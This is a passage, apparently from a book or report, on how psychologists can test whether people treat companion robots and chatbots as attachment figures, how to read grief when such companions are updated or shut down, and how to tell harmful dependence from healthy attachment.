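*Child-robot bonding as a safe haven* (Nozawa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to a proper safe-haven test with a robot. The researchers placed a robot in families' homes for seven days and staged a separation and reunion there, much as in the Strange Situation. They recorded heart activity throughout and timed how long each child was in physical contact with the robot. They used children in families without a robot as a comparison group.

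The children who had a robot touched it significantly more during the separation. Khan and Blagrove call this "the safe-haven outcome proper" because the children sought the robot when the attachment system should have been active. In most other research on robots and stress, the robot was only present.

The study didn't include a second robot, so we can't tell whether the children wanted their own robot or would have held any robot of that kind. A child whose mother has just left the room also has less to do, and may pick up the most interesting object nearby out of boredom. Comparing families with and without a robot doesn't settle this, because a child with no robot has nothing equivalent to pick up. Khan and Blagrove propose putting the same child through the separation with their own robot, with a matched robot and with no robot. A soft toy of similar size would be an inexpensive addition.

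A robot is also still a novelty after seven days, so the children may have been reaching for a new toy. This evidence concerns only children, who are used to seeking comfort from someone more capable, and an adult with a robot partner may behave differently.

Khan and Blagrove classify the result only as an effect on the body (non-specific regulation), which understates what the study found. Its most important finding was about what the children did, but the procedure has no classification for someone who seeks a robot when distressed and might have accepted a different one. In such cases, an assessor should still record that the person sought the robot.

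### Relief from loneliness

The experiments on loneliness are larger, but they used chatbots. In 2024 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues published the first causal evidence that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using an AI assistant built for tasks, mainly because participants felt heard. Over a week of daily use, participants kept getting relief, but it did not build up from one session to the next.

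These experiments are weak evidence that companions serve as safe havens, although De Freitas (2026) uses them to support that claim in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The researchers told participants what to do, so the experiments could not show whether a lonely person would have sought out the companion. The comparison with a stranger also counts against the claim. A stranger is not an attachment figure, so if a chatbot and a stranger relieve loneliness equally well, the relief does not require an attachment.

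A later trial found less benefit from a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen first-year student, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers used principles from relationship science to design Sam to give consistent support. Li (2025) notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that they registered their plan in advance.

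Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no more effective than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's account of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Li, the lead author, had thought the chatbot might do as well as the student.

De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The second objection matters more for a partner robot, since UBTech advertises long-term memory as a main feature of the U1. Meeting beforehand may have helped the human pairs, but being able to meet in person is a real advantage that people have. De Freitas also suggests that a human peer may offer extra benefits, such as a way into a wider circle of friends. First-semester students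 have unusually few friends and unusually many chances to make them, so the difference might be smaller for a 70-year-old who lives alone.

The two sets of results are compatible. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers measure loneliness right after a conversation with AI. Her co-author Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is pleasant at the time but may be less nourishing than human relationships. De Freitas's own finding that relief did not build up over a week is consistent with this.

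This evidence doesn't rule out a machine being a safe haven. A safe haven comforts a person when they are distressed, whereas loneliness over weeks depends on the relationships they have. A parent who comforts a child after a nightmare, for example, is not expected to make the next one less frightening. The trial by Li and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that a companion will cure loneliness, but it leaves open whether someone would turn to one when distressed.

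Surveys are more relevant to that question because they cover people who chose to use a companion. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. In another study, 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, describe Replika users who treat it as both a safe haven and a secure base, alongside their other attachment figures. These people apparently did turn to the companion when distressed, some of them extremely so. But the evidence is self-reported, and nobody offered them a matched alternative.

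### A hard task with the robot in the room

Khan and Blagrove borrow another experiment from dog research to test for a secure base. Horn and colleagues gave dogs a problem to solve with the owner absent, present but silent, present and encouraging, or replaced by a stranger. A dog that uses its owner as a secure base should keep trying longer when the owner is there, even if the owner does nothing. Cimarelli and colleagues later ran a similar test with former shelter dogs and other family dogs, and concluded that strangers did not provide a secure base.

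In the version for robots, the person takes the dog's place. The robot has to have been with them long enough to have a history. The person then works on a difficult or impossible puzzle for a fixed time, over several sessions, under these conditions:

- their own robot is absent
- their own robot is present but silent
- their own robot is present and encouraging, but gives no help with the puzzle
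- a matched robot is present but silent
- a matched robot is present and encouraging (an optional extra)

The researchers vary the order of the conditions between participants so that practice or boredom doesn't skew the comparison. They use video to time how long each person works and how soon the person first gives up, count the attempts, and note whether the person starts again after failing.

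Khan and Blagrove also look for checking back, which is glancing at the robot or speaking to it, particularly after a failure. Infants do something similar when they look at a parent from across a room and then carry on playing. They include this measure because encouragement can make anyone try harder for reasons unrelated to security.

The silent conditions are therefore the most informative. The table compares each condition with working with no robot in the room.

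| When the person keeps trying for longer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With their own robot, silent or encouraging, but not with the matched robot | Secure base |
| With either robot, but only when it encourages them | Encouragement |
| With their own robot, but only when it encourages them | Encouragement that works better from a familiar robot |
| With either robot, even when it is silent | Company, or the feeling of being watched |
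| In none of the conditions | No secure-base effect on this task |

Suppose Wen's psychologist runs this test while both robots are still in the living room. Wen works at the puzzle for an average of eight minutes, whether she has no robot with her or either robot sitting silently. She lasts thirteen minutes when her own robot encourages her and twelve when the other one does. Wen would probably say that her robot gives her confidence, and she would be right, but the confidence comes from what the robot says and hardly depends on which robot says it.

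Khan and Blagrove think this is the easiest of their tests to run. It needs a puzzle, a fixed camera and someone to code the video, but no blood or saliva samples. They also see an advantage in keeping the participant seated, because the test then suits robots of many shapes.

However, a robot could pass the puzzle test even if its owner never leaves the house. An adult's secure base usually works at a distance: someone takes a risk at work because they know their partner will be there in the evening. Khan and Blagrove's criteria also allow a new or uncertain environment in place of a puzzle, provided that exploring it has some downside. For a robot that can't walk, the assessor could have the owner visit somewhere unfamiliar, vary whether they can reach the robot through a phone app, and see how much of the place they explore.

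### Whether companions help people do more without them

There is less research on the secure base, and most of it again concerns software. De Freitas looks for "spillover", meaning benefits in the rest of a person's life. In a six-week study, college students who had a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students who did not, and felt more connected to their university. Their emotional and general well-being also improved.

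The feeling of connection to the university is the most relevant result because it concerns something other than the app. But the comparison group received nothing, so six weeks of a running club or weekly calls from a tutor might have had as much effect. A student can also feel more connected to a university without meeting anyone there.

A separate longitudinal study asked users how an AI companion had affected their dealings with other people. Those who saw the companion as more humanlike reported larger effects. De Freitas takes this to suggest that the effects depend on seeing the chatbot as humanlike. An equally possible explanation is that enthusiastic users describe both the companion and its effects generously, and asking their friends would have helped to test this.

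In the survey of American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions and 12% used them for role-play. Practice fits the idea of a secure base if it leads to attempts with other people. A shy boy who rehearses asking a classmate to lunch, and then asks her, has used the companion to explore, but if he rehearses every evening and never asks, he is using it to avoid the risk. The survey's percentages don't distinguish between these two uses.

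De Freitas says that the claim about the secure base "rests on the most tentative evidence" of the four markers, because researchers have found spillover but have rarely compared it with the effects of other kinds of support. He also acknowledges research that raises the opposite concern, that companions displace human contact. Caution is also warranted because a secure base has to make a difference only while it is available, and none of these studies varied the companion's availability to see whether people explored more or less.

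Psychotherapy sets a demanding standard for a secure base. Szondy and Fazekas (2024) explain in *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health* that a therapist may serve as a client's safe haven and secure base, and that in successful therapy the client comes to find these functions in other relationships too. They consider it an open question whether a robot therapist could have the same effect. A robot partner that leaves its owner with no more human support than before is a poor secure base, however confident the owner feels beside it. This holds even though UBTech is not selling therapy and people don't usually expect a spouse to make them more attached to others.

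### Signs to record at home

Most assessors will not have a second robot or a way to run sessions, but they can ask the owner to keep a diary for several weeks, compare it with the robot's log, and ask a relative what has changed. The following signs are useful, but each could have an innocent explanation or mislead the assessor.

| What to record | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
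| Whom the owner goes to first after bad news or a nightmare | Safe haven | The robot may be the only one awake |
| Whether the owner starts more conversations on bad days | Safe haven | A bad day may also mean more time at home |
| Whether the owner calms down and returns to what they were doing | Safe haven | Most people calm down eventually |
| Outings and meetings with other people | Secure base | The weather, a new job or recovery from an earlier low point may explain a rise |
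| Plans discussed with the robot and then carried out | Secure base | The owner may have done these things anyway |
| Brief check-ins through an app while out | Secure base | Notifications may prompt them, and anxious checking looks similar |

Time spent near the robot is easy to measure, but it can include the robot's approaches to its owner as well as the owner's own proximity seeking. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, a study of people living with a Lovot, one woman said that the robot followed her around the house and flapped its wings when she came home. A sensor that logged how often they were together would not have distinguished her approaches from the robot's.

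Habit causes a similar problem. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom talked to the app before bed or over lunch, or kept it open while they worked. If someone talks to a robot every night at eleven, a conversation at eleven on the night of a funeral isn't evidence that she sought comfort from it. The assessor has to compare bad days with ordinary ones and look for contact that breaks the routine. Leaving the funeral early to get home to the robot would be much stronger evidence.

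People may buy a companion robot when they are at their loneliest, after a divorce or a move, and many would have started going out again without it. An assessor who starts counting outings on the day the robot arrives will credit it with their recovery. Calendars, bank statements and relatives can help the assessor estimate what the owner's life was like a year earlier.

Wen's psychologist doesn't want to frighten her, so she uses a diary to check whether Wen treats the robot as a safe haven. Over eight weeks Wen records nine bad occasions, including a fall on the stairs and the death of a patient she liked. She goes to the robot first on seven of them. On two of those seven, her sister was staying in the flat and was awake. Those two are stronger evidence than the other five because Wen had someone else to go to. In the same eight weeks she goes out five times for something other than work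 or shopping, compared with six in the same weeks of the previous year.

The psychologist records that the robot probably serves as a safe haven for Wen, though she has not tested this by experiment. She has found no sign that it serves as a secure base. Under Khan and Blagrove's rules, Wen's relationship with the robot still counts as an affiliative preference.

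## Interpreting distress when the robot is taken away

When Wen's robot spent nine days at the repair shop, she rang the shop almost every day and slept badly. Her distress suggests that she has a bond with the robot, because distress at involuntary separation is one of Ainsworth's criteria for an affectional bond. It doesn't show that she gets security from the robot, or that the relationship harms her. Her sister thinks it proves that the relationship is unhealthy, but a happily married woman would also sleep badly if her husband were in hospital.

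Khan and Blagrove attribute separation distress to a fall in the activity of the body's own opioids, together with a hormone signal that starts the stress response. They also describe Hofer's finding that a rodent mother regulates her pup's heart rate, temperature and metabolism through separate channels, so removing her takes away several kinds of regulation at once. So a body that has adjusted to a partner will react badly to losing that partner, whether or not the relationship was good.

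Describing ordinary grief in terms of opioids can make it sound like drug withdrawal. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which psychologists examined 12 studies and found too little evidence to establish either a distinct behavioural addiction to robots or chatbots or true attachment to them.

Neither grief nor calm is conclusive evidence of whether an owner's dependence is harmful. An owner high in attachment avoidance may show little distress, as some of Ainsworth's infants did when separated from their mothers, and an owner who expects the robot back soon has little reason to protest.

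### Grief, disappointment and annoyance

People also get upset about losing things they have no bond with. Someone whose washing machine breaks is annoyed until it is repaired or replaced. A customer who dislikes an update feels she has received less than she paid for, and a refund might satisfy her. Separation distress, with its protest, searching and grief, concerns one particular figure, so a working substitute doesn't relieve it.

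*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports both kinds of reaction in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions and chatbots. The researchers used a language model to pick out posts about endings, then analysed about 800 by hand. Users who gave the companion a personal name and called it "he" or "she" tended to write about heartbreak. Those who described it as a service tended to write about a fault and ask whether others had it too. This doesn't show that treating a companion as a person causes the grief, because the researchers took the description and the emotion from the same posts, and someone who is already upset may be more likely to write "she".

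With software, searching can take the unusual form of trying to rebuild what was lost. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), users responded to disruptive updates by writing instructions for how the companion should behave, or by moving it to another company's model. Some users described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept trying for a long time. One repeatedly loaded archived conversations and letters into a new system, expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again", and described being unable to stop.

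People may copy a character to another service without grieving for it. A lawyer who has spent months configuring an assistant, for example, will also want to keep her settings. Researchers therefore need to measure grief and disappointment separately.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 120 Replika users to imagine that seven things had ceased to exist, one at a time: their Replika, a pet, and a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Participants first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that they would not use the later questions to express those feelings. They then rated whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. The team published a later version of this research in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

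Replika users expected to mourn its loss more than that of any of the other products. On a 100-point scale, average expected mourning was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Expected disappointment differed much less between Replika and the other products, averaging 75 for both Replika and a favourite app.

This is good evidence that mourning and disappointment are different reactions, but weaker evidence about how people behave after a loss, because the participants only imagined one. They also came from Replika's official online communities, where the company's chief executive helped post the survey, so the most devoted users were probably over-represented.

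A real interruption, such as a repair, would let researchers better distinguish grief from annoyance and disappointment. They could lend the owner a robot of the same model and refund the days lost. Annoyance should end once the loan robot works, and disappointment should shrink with the refund, but grief should persist despite both. Wen hardly touched her loan robot and kept calling the shop, which looks more like grief than annoyance.

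### Two updates that changed a companion

The best evidence about real losses comes from two software updates. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

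The second update was OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which the company had announced in advance. Users found the new model colder and less flattering than the one it replaced.

De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) gives the main results from the published study.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
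|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The mental health figures cover only posts that already expressed a loss, so they don't mean that a fifth of Replika users became ill. De Freitas also told Boles that the team had measured language and had not made clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

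In the early version of their paper, De Freitas and colleagues also checked whether Replika users complain every February or after every update. They found no comparable rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it completely.

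Many users were also angry customers. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, while posts matching a list of mental health terms rose from 4 to 63. The counts aren't directly comparable, since one word is easier to search for than a range of symptoms, but they show that a rise in negative posts cannot by itself measure grief. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so some of the change may come from people who had rarely posted before.

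Replika users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT users, which fits how close each group felt to the software. The team asked 101 Replika users to show how close they felt to various people and products by choosing from seven drawings of two circles, ranging from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. The users rated Replika as closer than a close friend but less close than a close family member. De Freitas notes that in a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

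Closeness may explain only part of the difference. Luka made its change without warning, whereas OpenAI announced its change. Replika users also experienced something like a rejection, because the companion was still there but turned them down. Attachment theory can treat this as a separation, since Bowlby counted an attachment figure's failure to respond as a threat. But rejection by a partner hurts in ways that a partner's absence does not, and the Reddit posts don't separate the two.

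De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that left the companion either unchanged or cold and uninterested. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 when the companion was unchanged, 51 when it had turned cold, and 39 when it had turned cold but users could go back to the old version. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the posts, although it too concerns an imagined loss.

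OpenAI twice removed GPT-4o, the model that many users missed, from ChatGPT. It restored the model for paying customers within days of the GPT-5 launch, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The Reddit figures cover only the first removal, so they don't show how users reacted to the permanent one.

### Companions that disappeared completely

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, studied how its users reacted. One user, Mike, had created a companion called Anne. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, he says, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," and hopes she can come back. Other users held digital funerals.

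According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Banks found that users alternated between seeing the closure as the end of a product, a break-up and a death. An assessor who interviews a user only once, on a day when she describes it as the end of a product, could easily mistake the user's grief for disappointment.

A larger closure followed in China. News broke on 4 July 2026 that Doubao, a general-purpose AI service, would shut down the agents its users had built, and it did so on 15 July. Ling and Zou's *After the lights go out* (2026) collected 5,372 posts about the closure from the social network Weibo and followed 114 accounts that had posted both before and after it. Before the closure, those accounts wrote 228 posts about moving an agent elsewhere and 68 about rebuilding one, but only 27 about using another service as a substitute.

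The posts Ling and Zou collected don't establish that almost nobody would accept a replacement. Their search terms included words for saving and moving agents, which would have brought in more posts about doing so. They also counted news reports and reposts, so a post didn't have to describe its author's own relationship.

Users who used more relational language before the closure, such as farewells and shared memories, later wrote more about both rebuilding the agent and finding a substitute service. An owner who looks for another companion may therefore still be grieving the one they lost.

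At least two large Chinese services removed user-built agents on 15 July. Interviews with users of such agents help show what they lost. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, describes her last conversation with an agent she regarded as her partner. They were discussing dinner, and when she told him to wait for her to come home, the app replied that the agent no longer existed. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. At night she read their old conversations until she fell asleep.

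Xiao Jing, a graduate student, spent the last days trying to move her partner of two years to another app, but she couldn't transfer the conversations because another user had created the character. Cheng Yu was also distressed, but she had accepted that her partner was gone. A test that counted only attempts at recovery would have missed her distress.

### Devices that outlast the character

An owner can lose a robot's body and its character separately. AIBO owners who sent their robot dogs for repair lost the use of the body. When a company switches off its servers, the owner keeps a body that no longer behaves like the companion.

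Jibo was a tabletop robot for families. After its maker failed, owners learned in 2019 that the servers would close when their robots played a recorded farewell. In December 2024 Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was shutting down. Moxie depended on the company's online service, so parents had to explain to young children why their robot would stop talking.

Akihiko Kondo's case is closer to that of a partner robot. In 2018 he held a wedding in Tokyo with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer. He could talk to her through a device that projected her as a hologram, until its maker ended the service in 2020. Kondo still had the device and considered himself married, but he could no longer talk to her.

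These cases show that people can grieve for a character while the hardware is still in the house, but the evidence is anecdotal. Ling and Zou cite more systematic work on social media posts about robots that had stopped operating. The posters used human pronouns for the robots and wrote as if in mourning. Such posts often come from people who never owned the robot, and their sympathy for it isn't separation distress.

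An assessor should record which part of the robot the owner lost. If UBTech stopped supporting the U1's language model, the owner would still have the life-sized body, which she might find comforting or unbearable. Her reaction would also give some of the information that the substitution test is meant to provide, since an owner attached to the character should be distressed even though the familiar body is still there.

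### Why these losses are hard to mourn

Human relationships also end suddenly, but rarely for the reasons that *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* lists. A chatbot's maker may go bankrupt or run into legal trouble, the user's device may break, or the user may no longer be able to afford the subscription. Bankruptcy or legal trouble ends thousands of relationships on the same day. The user can't argue with the decision, and the companion has usually given no sign that the relationship was in trouble.

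When users all lose a companion at the same time, they can at least find others who are mourning. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of people who used companion software and found that online forums could give users the recognition they lacked elsewhere.

Psychologists call grief that other people don't accept as legitimate "disenfranchised grief". A widow can expect time off work, visitors and a funeral, but Cheng Yu had told nobody about her relationship, so nobody knew it had ended. Grief may be severe partly because the person has had to hide it. An assessor who treats the severity of grief as a measure of how unhealthy the bond was will judge isolated people too harshly.

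Hidden grief can also look like a consumer complaint. 姜 writes that users who had lost their agents seemed to avoid the word "love" and insisted that they were not emotionally dependent but were defending their digital property. Some may have meant it, but others had good reason to prefer that explanation, particularly because new Chinese rules warning companies against encouraging emotional dependence took effect on the day of the closure. If a person talks only about property rights, an assessor should also ask how they have been spending their nights.

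Distress after an update is also hard to interpret because the companion may still answer but seem like a stranger. Psychologists call this an "ambiguous loss", a term they also use when someone goes missing and the family doesn't know whether to mourn or keep looking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Prolonged attempts to restore the companion may therefore reflect how the company handled the change more than the owner's attachment anxiety.

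Nobody yet knows how often such grief becomes a clinical problem. The symptoms in Alcívar Ponce and colleagues' review came largely from what users wrote or told interviewers, without standard clinical measures, and the studies could not establish cause. Some users had insomnia or unresolved grief. Others began to spend more time with people after losing the companion, so real distress doesn't always leave someone worse off.

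### Whether the bond or the company caused the harm

De Freitas told Boles, "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se." He thinks the risk is that attachment leaves users vulnerable to what the company does. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) places the problem in the product, listing vulnerability to being discontinued and the lack of any natural end to the relationship among companions' potentially harmful traits.

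Both views are reasonable, because this kind of harm usually has two causes, here the user's attachment and the company's decision to close the service. A user without a bond would have minded the Soulmate closure little, and Mike would not have been grieving that week if the company had kept the app running. But blaming the user's attachment would be like blaming a tenant's fondness for her flat for her distress at a sudden eviction. The company chose how and when to end the service, and it could have foreseen the grief.

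Harm from dependence has to come from relying on the machine, so the assessor needs to know how the person was living before it disappeared. Suppose two owners each cry for three weeks after a service closes. One had been working, sleeping well and seeing friends throughout the relationship. The other had stopped answering her friends' calls a year earlier. Their grief looks the same, but only the second owner showed signs of harm before the closure.

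The first owner still faced a risk, because her wellbeing had come to depend partly on one company's servers. The assessor should record this as a risk of the product, since it could justify requiring companies to give more notice of a closure even if no owner had been harmed before the closure, but it doesn't justify telling her that she was wrong to love the robot.

People who have just lost a companion are unreliable sources on what the relationship was like. They may idealise it or, if they feel foolish, exaggerate how bad it was. Records made during the relationship, such as work rotas, messages to friends and any diary the owner kept, are more reliable.

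### Taking a robot away in order to measure distress

An assessor has to observe some distress to establish that an owner has a tie to her robot, and may be tempted to cause it. The Strange Situation does cause distress, but only for a few minutes, until the mother comes back. If an assessor told an owner that her robot's memory was gone in order to watch her reaction, she would grieve as if the loss were real, and learning that the assessor had lied wouldn't undo that.

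Adults can agree to go without a machine for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time socialising and met more people in person.

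This shows that a separation study can be practical and that going without AI can do people good. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and people who couldn't face two weeks without it presumably didn't volunteer. The results don't show that it would be safe to take away someone's partner for 14 days.

Consent is harder to obtain when the machine is a companion. Suppose a research team lends people partner robots for a year, and everyone agrees at the start that the team may remove the robot for a week in the tenth month. The robot is an unfamiliar appliance when participants agree to this, but by the tenth month it may be the figure they turn to when frightened. Nobody could have told them at the start how large the risk of removing it would become, so their original consent doesn't cover the separation they now face.

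Studies usually protect participants by letting them leave whenever they like. But if leaving means returning the robot, the most attached participants are the least free to refuse a separation. They may accept a week without the robot because refusing would mean losing it permanently. Researchers should therefore have someone outside the team ask for consent again shortly before the separation, and promise that refusing will not affect whether the participant keeps the robot.

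Asking participants again will tend to make the study underestimate distress, because those who would be most distressed are the most likely to say no. Researchers should accept this bias and report how many people refused, since refusal is weak evidence about the bond.

If a separation goes ahead, it should be short, with a known return date and no change to the robot's character or memories. Participants should be able to end it early, and someone should check on them. People at risk of suicide, or with nobody else to turn to, should not take part. These safeguards limit what researchers can learn, because distress during a week-long separation with a known end is probably milder than distress after a permanent closure.

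The assessor usually doesn't need to cause a separation. Robots break down, services have outages and owners go on holiday, and an assessor who has arranged to keep records can observe how the owner responds. Wen's psychologist already has evidence from the nine days the robot was in the repair shop. By taking it away again, she would learn little more about whether Wen has a bond with the robot, and nothing about whether that bond was harming Wen while the robot was at home.

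## Telling harmful dependence from healthy attachment

Wen's sister worries that the robot is harming Wen. To judge whether it is, the psychologist has to look at how the rest of Wen's life has changed since she began relying on it. Wen's preference for her own robot, her habit of going to it for comfort and her distress during the repair aren't enough to show whether her sister is right.

### Attachment and dependency

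Until the mid-1950s, psychoanalysts and learning theorists agreed that an infant becomes tied to its mother because she meets its bodily needs, above all for food. They called the tie "dependency" and expected children to grow out of it once they could feed themselves and use a toilet. *Attachment Theory, Separation Anxiety, and Mourning* (Bowlby, 1975) describes two findings from animals that counted against this view. Konrad Lorenz found that the young of some bird species bond with a mother figure just by being around it. Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a dummy mother that never fed them, as long as it was soft.

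Bowlby introduced the term "attachment" in 1958 and later gave several reasons for dropping "dependence". One was that a person can depend on someone without wanting to be near them, feeling strongly about them or caring who they are. A hospital patient, for instance, depends on whichever nurse is on duty. Bowlby also thought "dependence" was unfair, because calling people dependent usually disparages them, while calling them attached can be a compliment.

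Ainsworth (1969), in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, drew a similar distinction. A dependent person wants help, attention or approval and cares little who provides it, while an attached person wants a particular individual, and the attachment lasts through absences and changes of circumstance. Ainsworth also noted that children form ties to specific people while they are developing the skills they need for independence. This is puzzling if dependence and independence are opposite ends of one scale.

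An owner can therefore be attached to a robot, dependent on it, both or neither, so an assessor who finds no attachment still has to check for harm from dependence. A man who needs a robot to remind him about his insulin, and would be content with any robot that did so, is dependent without being attached. If he stops tracking his own doses and falls ill when the robot breaks, his dependence has harmed him, even though he would fail Khan and Blagrove's test of selectivity.

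### The dependency paradox

The psychologist Brooke Feeney looked for Ainsworth's puzzle in adult couples. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), she hypothesized that people become less dependent and more self-sufficient when their partners accept their dependence at times they need support. She called this the dependency paradox.

The research included two studies and used several methods, including couples' own reports, laboratory observation and a task in which experimenters controlled how much help people got. *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about the research, describes the task. One member of each couple rated how much they accepted the other's dependence, for example by being responsive to the other's needs. The other sat in a separate room with difficult puzzles and a computer for exchanging messages with their partner. An experimenter actually wrote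 the partner's messages, which offered hints, advice and sometimes complete solutions. People with more accepting partners solved more of the puzzles by themselves and were more likely to reject the help.

In the other study, participants named a personal goal they wanted to reach on their own. Six months later, those with more accepting partners were more likely to have reached it without their partner's direct help.

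The blog post concludes that people who depend more on their partners are more independent. Feeney makes the narrower claim that people are more independent when their partners respond well to their needs. The studies measured this responsiveness, and someone can have a very responsive partner whom they seldom need. So the dependency paradox gives no reason to think that using a robot more will make its owner more independent.

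It is also unclear whether a partner's acceptance leads to independence or the reverse. The experimenters controlled the messages, but they could not assign people to accepting or unaccepting partners. Partners may find it easy to be patient with capable people who rarely ask for help, in which case the independence would explain the acceptance. Following couples for six months shows which came first but doesn't rule out this explanation.

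However, two experiments by Fitzsimons and Finkel suggest that thinking about a partner's help can reduce a person's own effort. In the first, described in Scientific American's *The Partner Paradox*, women in their thirties thought about how their partner had helped them with a health and fitness goal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*, they then planned to put less effort into that goal over the coming week than a comparison group did. In the second, 74 students could put off an academic task by playing with a puzzle, and those who had thought about a partner's help with their studies put the task off for longer.

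The two sets of results probably concern different kinds of support. The accepting partners in Feeney's study responded to distress, whereas Fitzsimons and Finkel's participants thought about practical help with the goal itself. If this explains the difference, a robot that calms its owner before a job interview is less likely to reduce her effort than one that writes her applications.

*Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* found that people with strongly dependent attitudes tended to feel worse after receiving daily emotional support from their romantic partners. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) argues that a partner can ease someone's attachment anxiety by supporting both their dependence and their independence. A robot that only comforts someone would support their dependence but not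 their independence.

### Judging dependence by what happens to the rest of life

The psychologist Robert Bornstein, who studies dependency as a personality trait, also thinks it can be good or bad. *An Interactionist Perspective on Interpersonal Dependency* defines it as a tendency to look to others for nurturance, guidance, protection and support even when one could manage alone. Dependent people are more likely to be violent towards a partner when the relationship is under threat, but also more conscientious about following medical treatment. The bookseller Perlego's page for *Healthy Dependency*, a popular book Bornstein wrote with Languirand, describes healthy dependency as a flexible middle ground between rigid independence and unhealthy overdependence. People in the middle can lean on others, keep a strong sense of self and ask for help without guilt.

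This account is a useful reminder that too little dependence is also a problem. A man who has never told anyone he was frightened, and now tells a robot, may be moving towards the healthy middle. But Bornstein describes a person's general habits, while an assessor has to judge one relationship, and someone who is flexible with people can still be rigid with a machine.

The strength of someone's dependence also doesn't show how isolated they are. *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* found that patients who depended more on their care tended to have a better working relationship with their therapist. Their dependence was almost uncorrelated with how little support they felt they had from other people (*r* = −0.08).

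Attachment theory suggests a better test. Comfort switches the attachment system off, so an owner who goes to her robot for comfort should then turn to something else. Over hundreds of such visits in a year, her life should stay as full as it was or become fuller, even if she goes to the robot more often. If she goes to it more often while doing less elsewhere, she is getting comfort without returning to the rest of her life.

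An owner's dependence on the machine is probably harmful if it grows while she explores less, sees less of other people or becomes less healthy.

| | The rest of her life holds steady or widens | The rest of her life narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance grows | Probably healthy | Probably harmful, if the reliance is the cause |
| Reliance is steady or falls | No sign of harm | Look first for another cause, such as illness |

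Talking to a robot more can be a result of going out less rather than its cause, so the assessor has to check which it is. A woman with worsening arthritis, for example, will go out less and may talk to her robot more because she is at home. The assessor can look at which change came first and at what she did when the robot was away. The assessor should also leave out the first few weeks, because reliance on any new machine starts from zero and can only grow.

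The test could miss harm to an owner who had no friends when she bought the robot, because she had no friendships to lose. For her, the comparison has to be with what would probably have happened without the robot. If she has turned down two colleagues who invited her out, the robot may be keeping her from making friends.

Wen's dependence does not look harmful on the evidence so far, because neither her use of the robot nor her number of outings has changed much. The psychologist would still want to know about Wen's health and whether she sees less of her sister.

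### An experiment with warmer and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. The trials tested whether AI designed to form a relationship with users makes them want it more and whether it benefits them.

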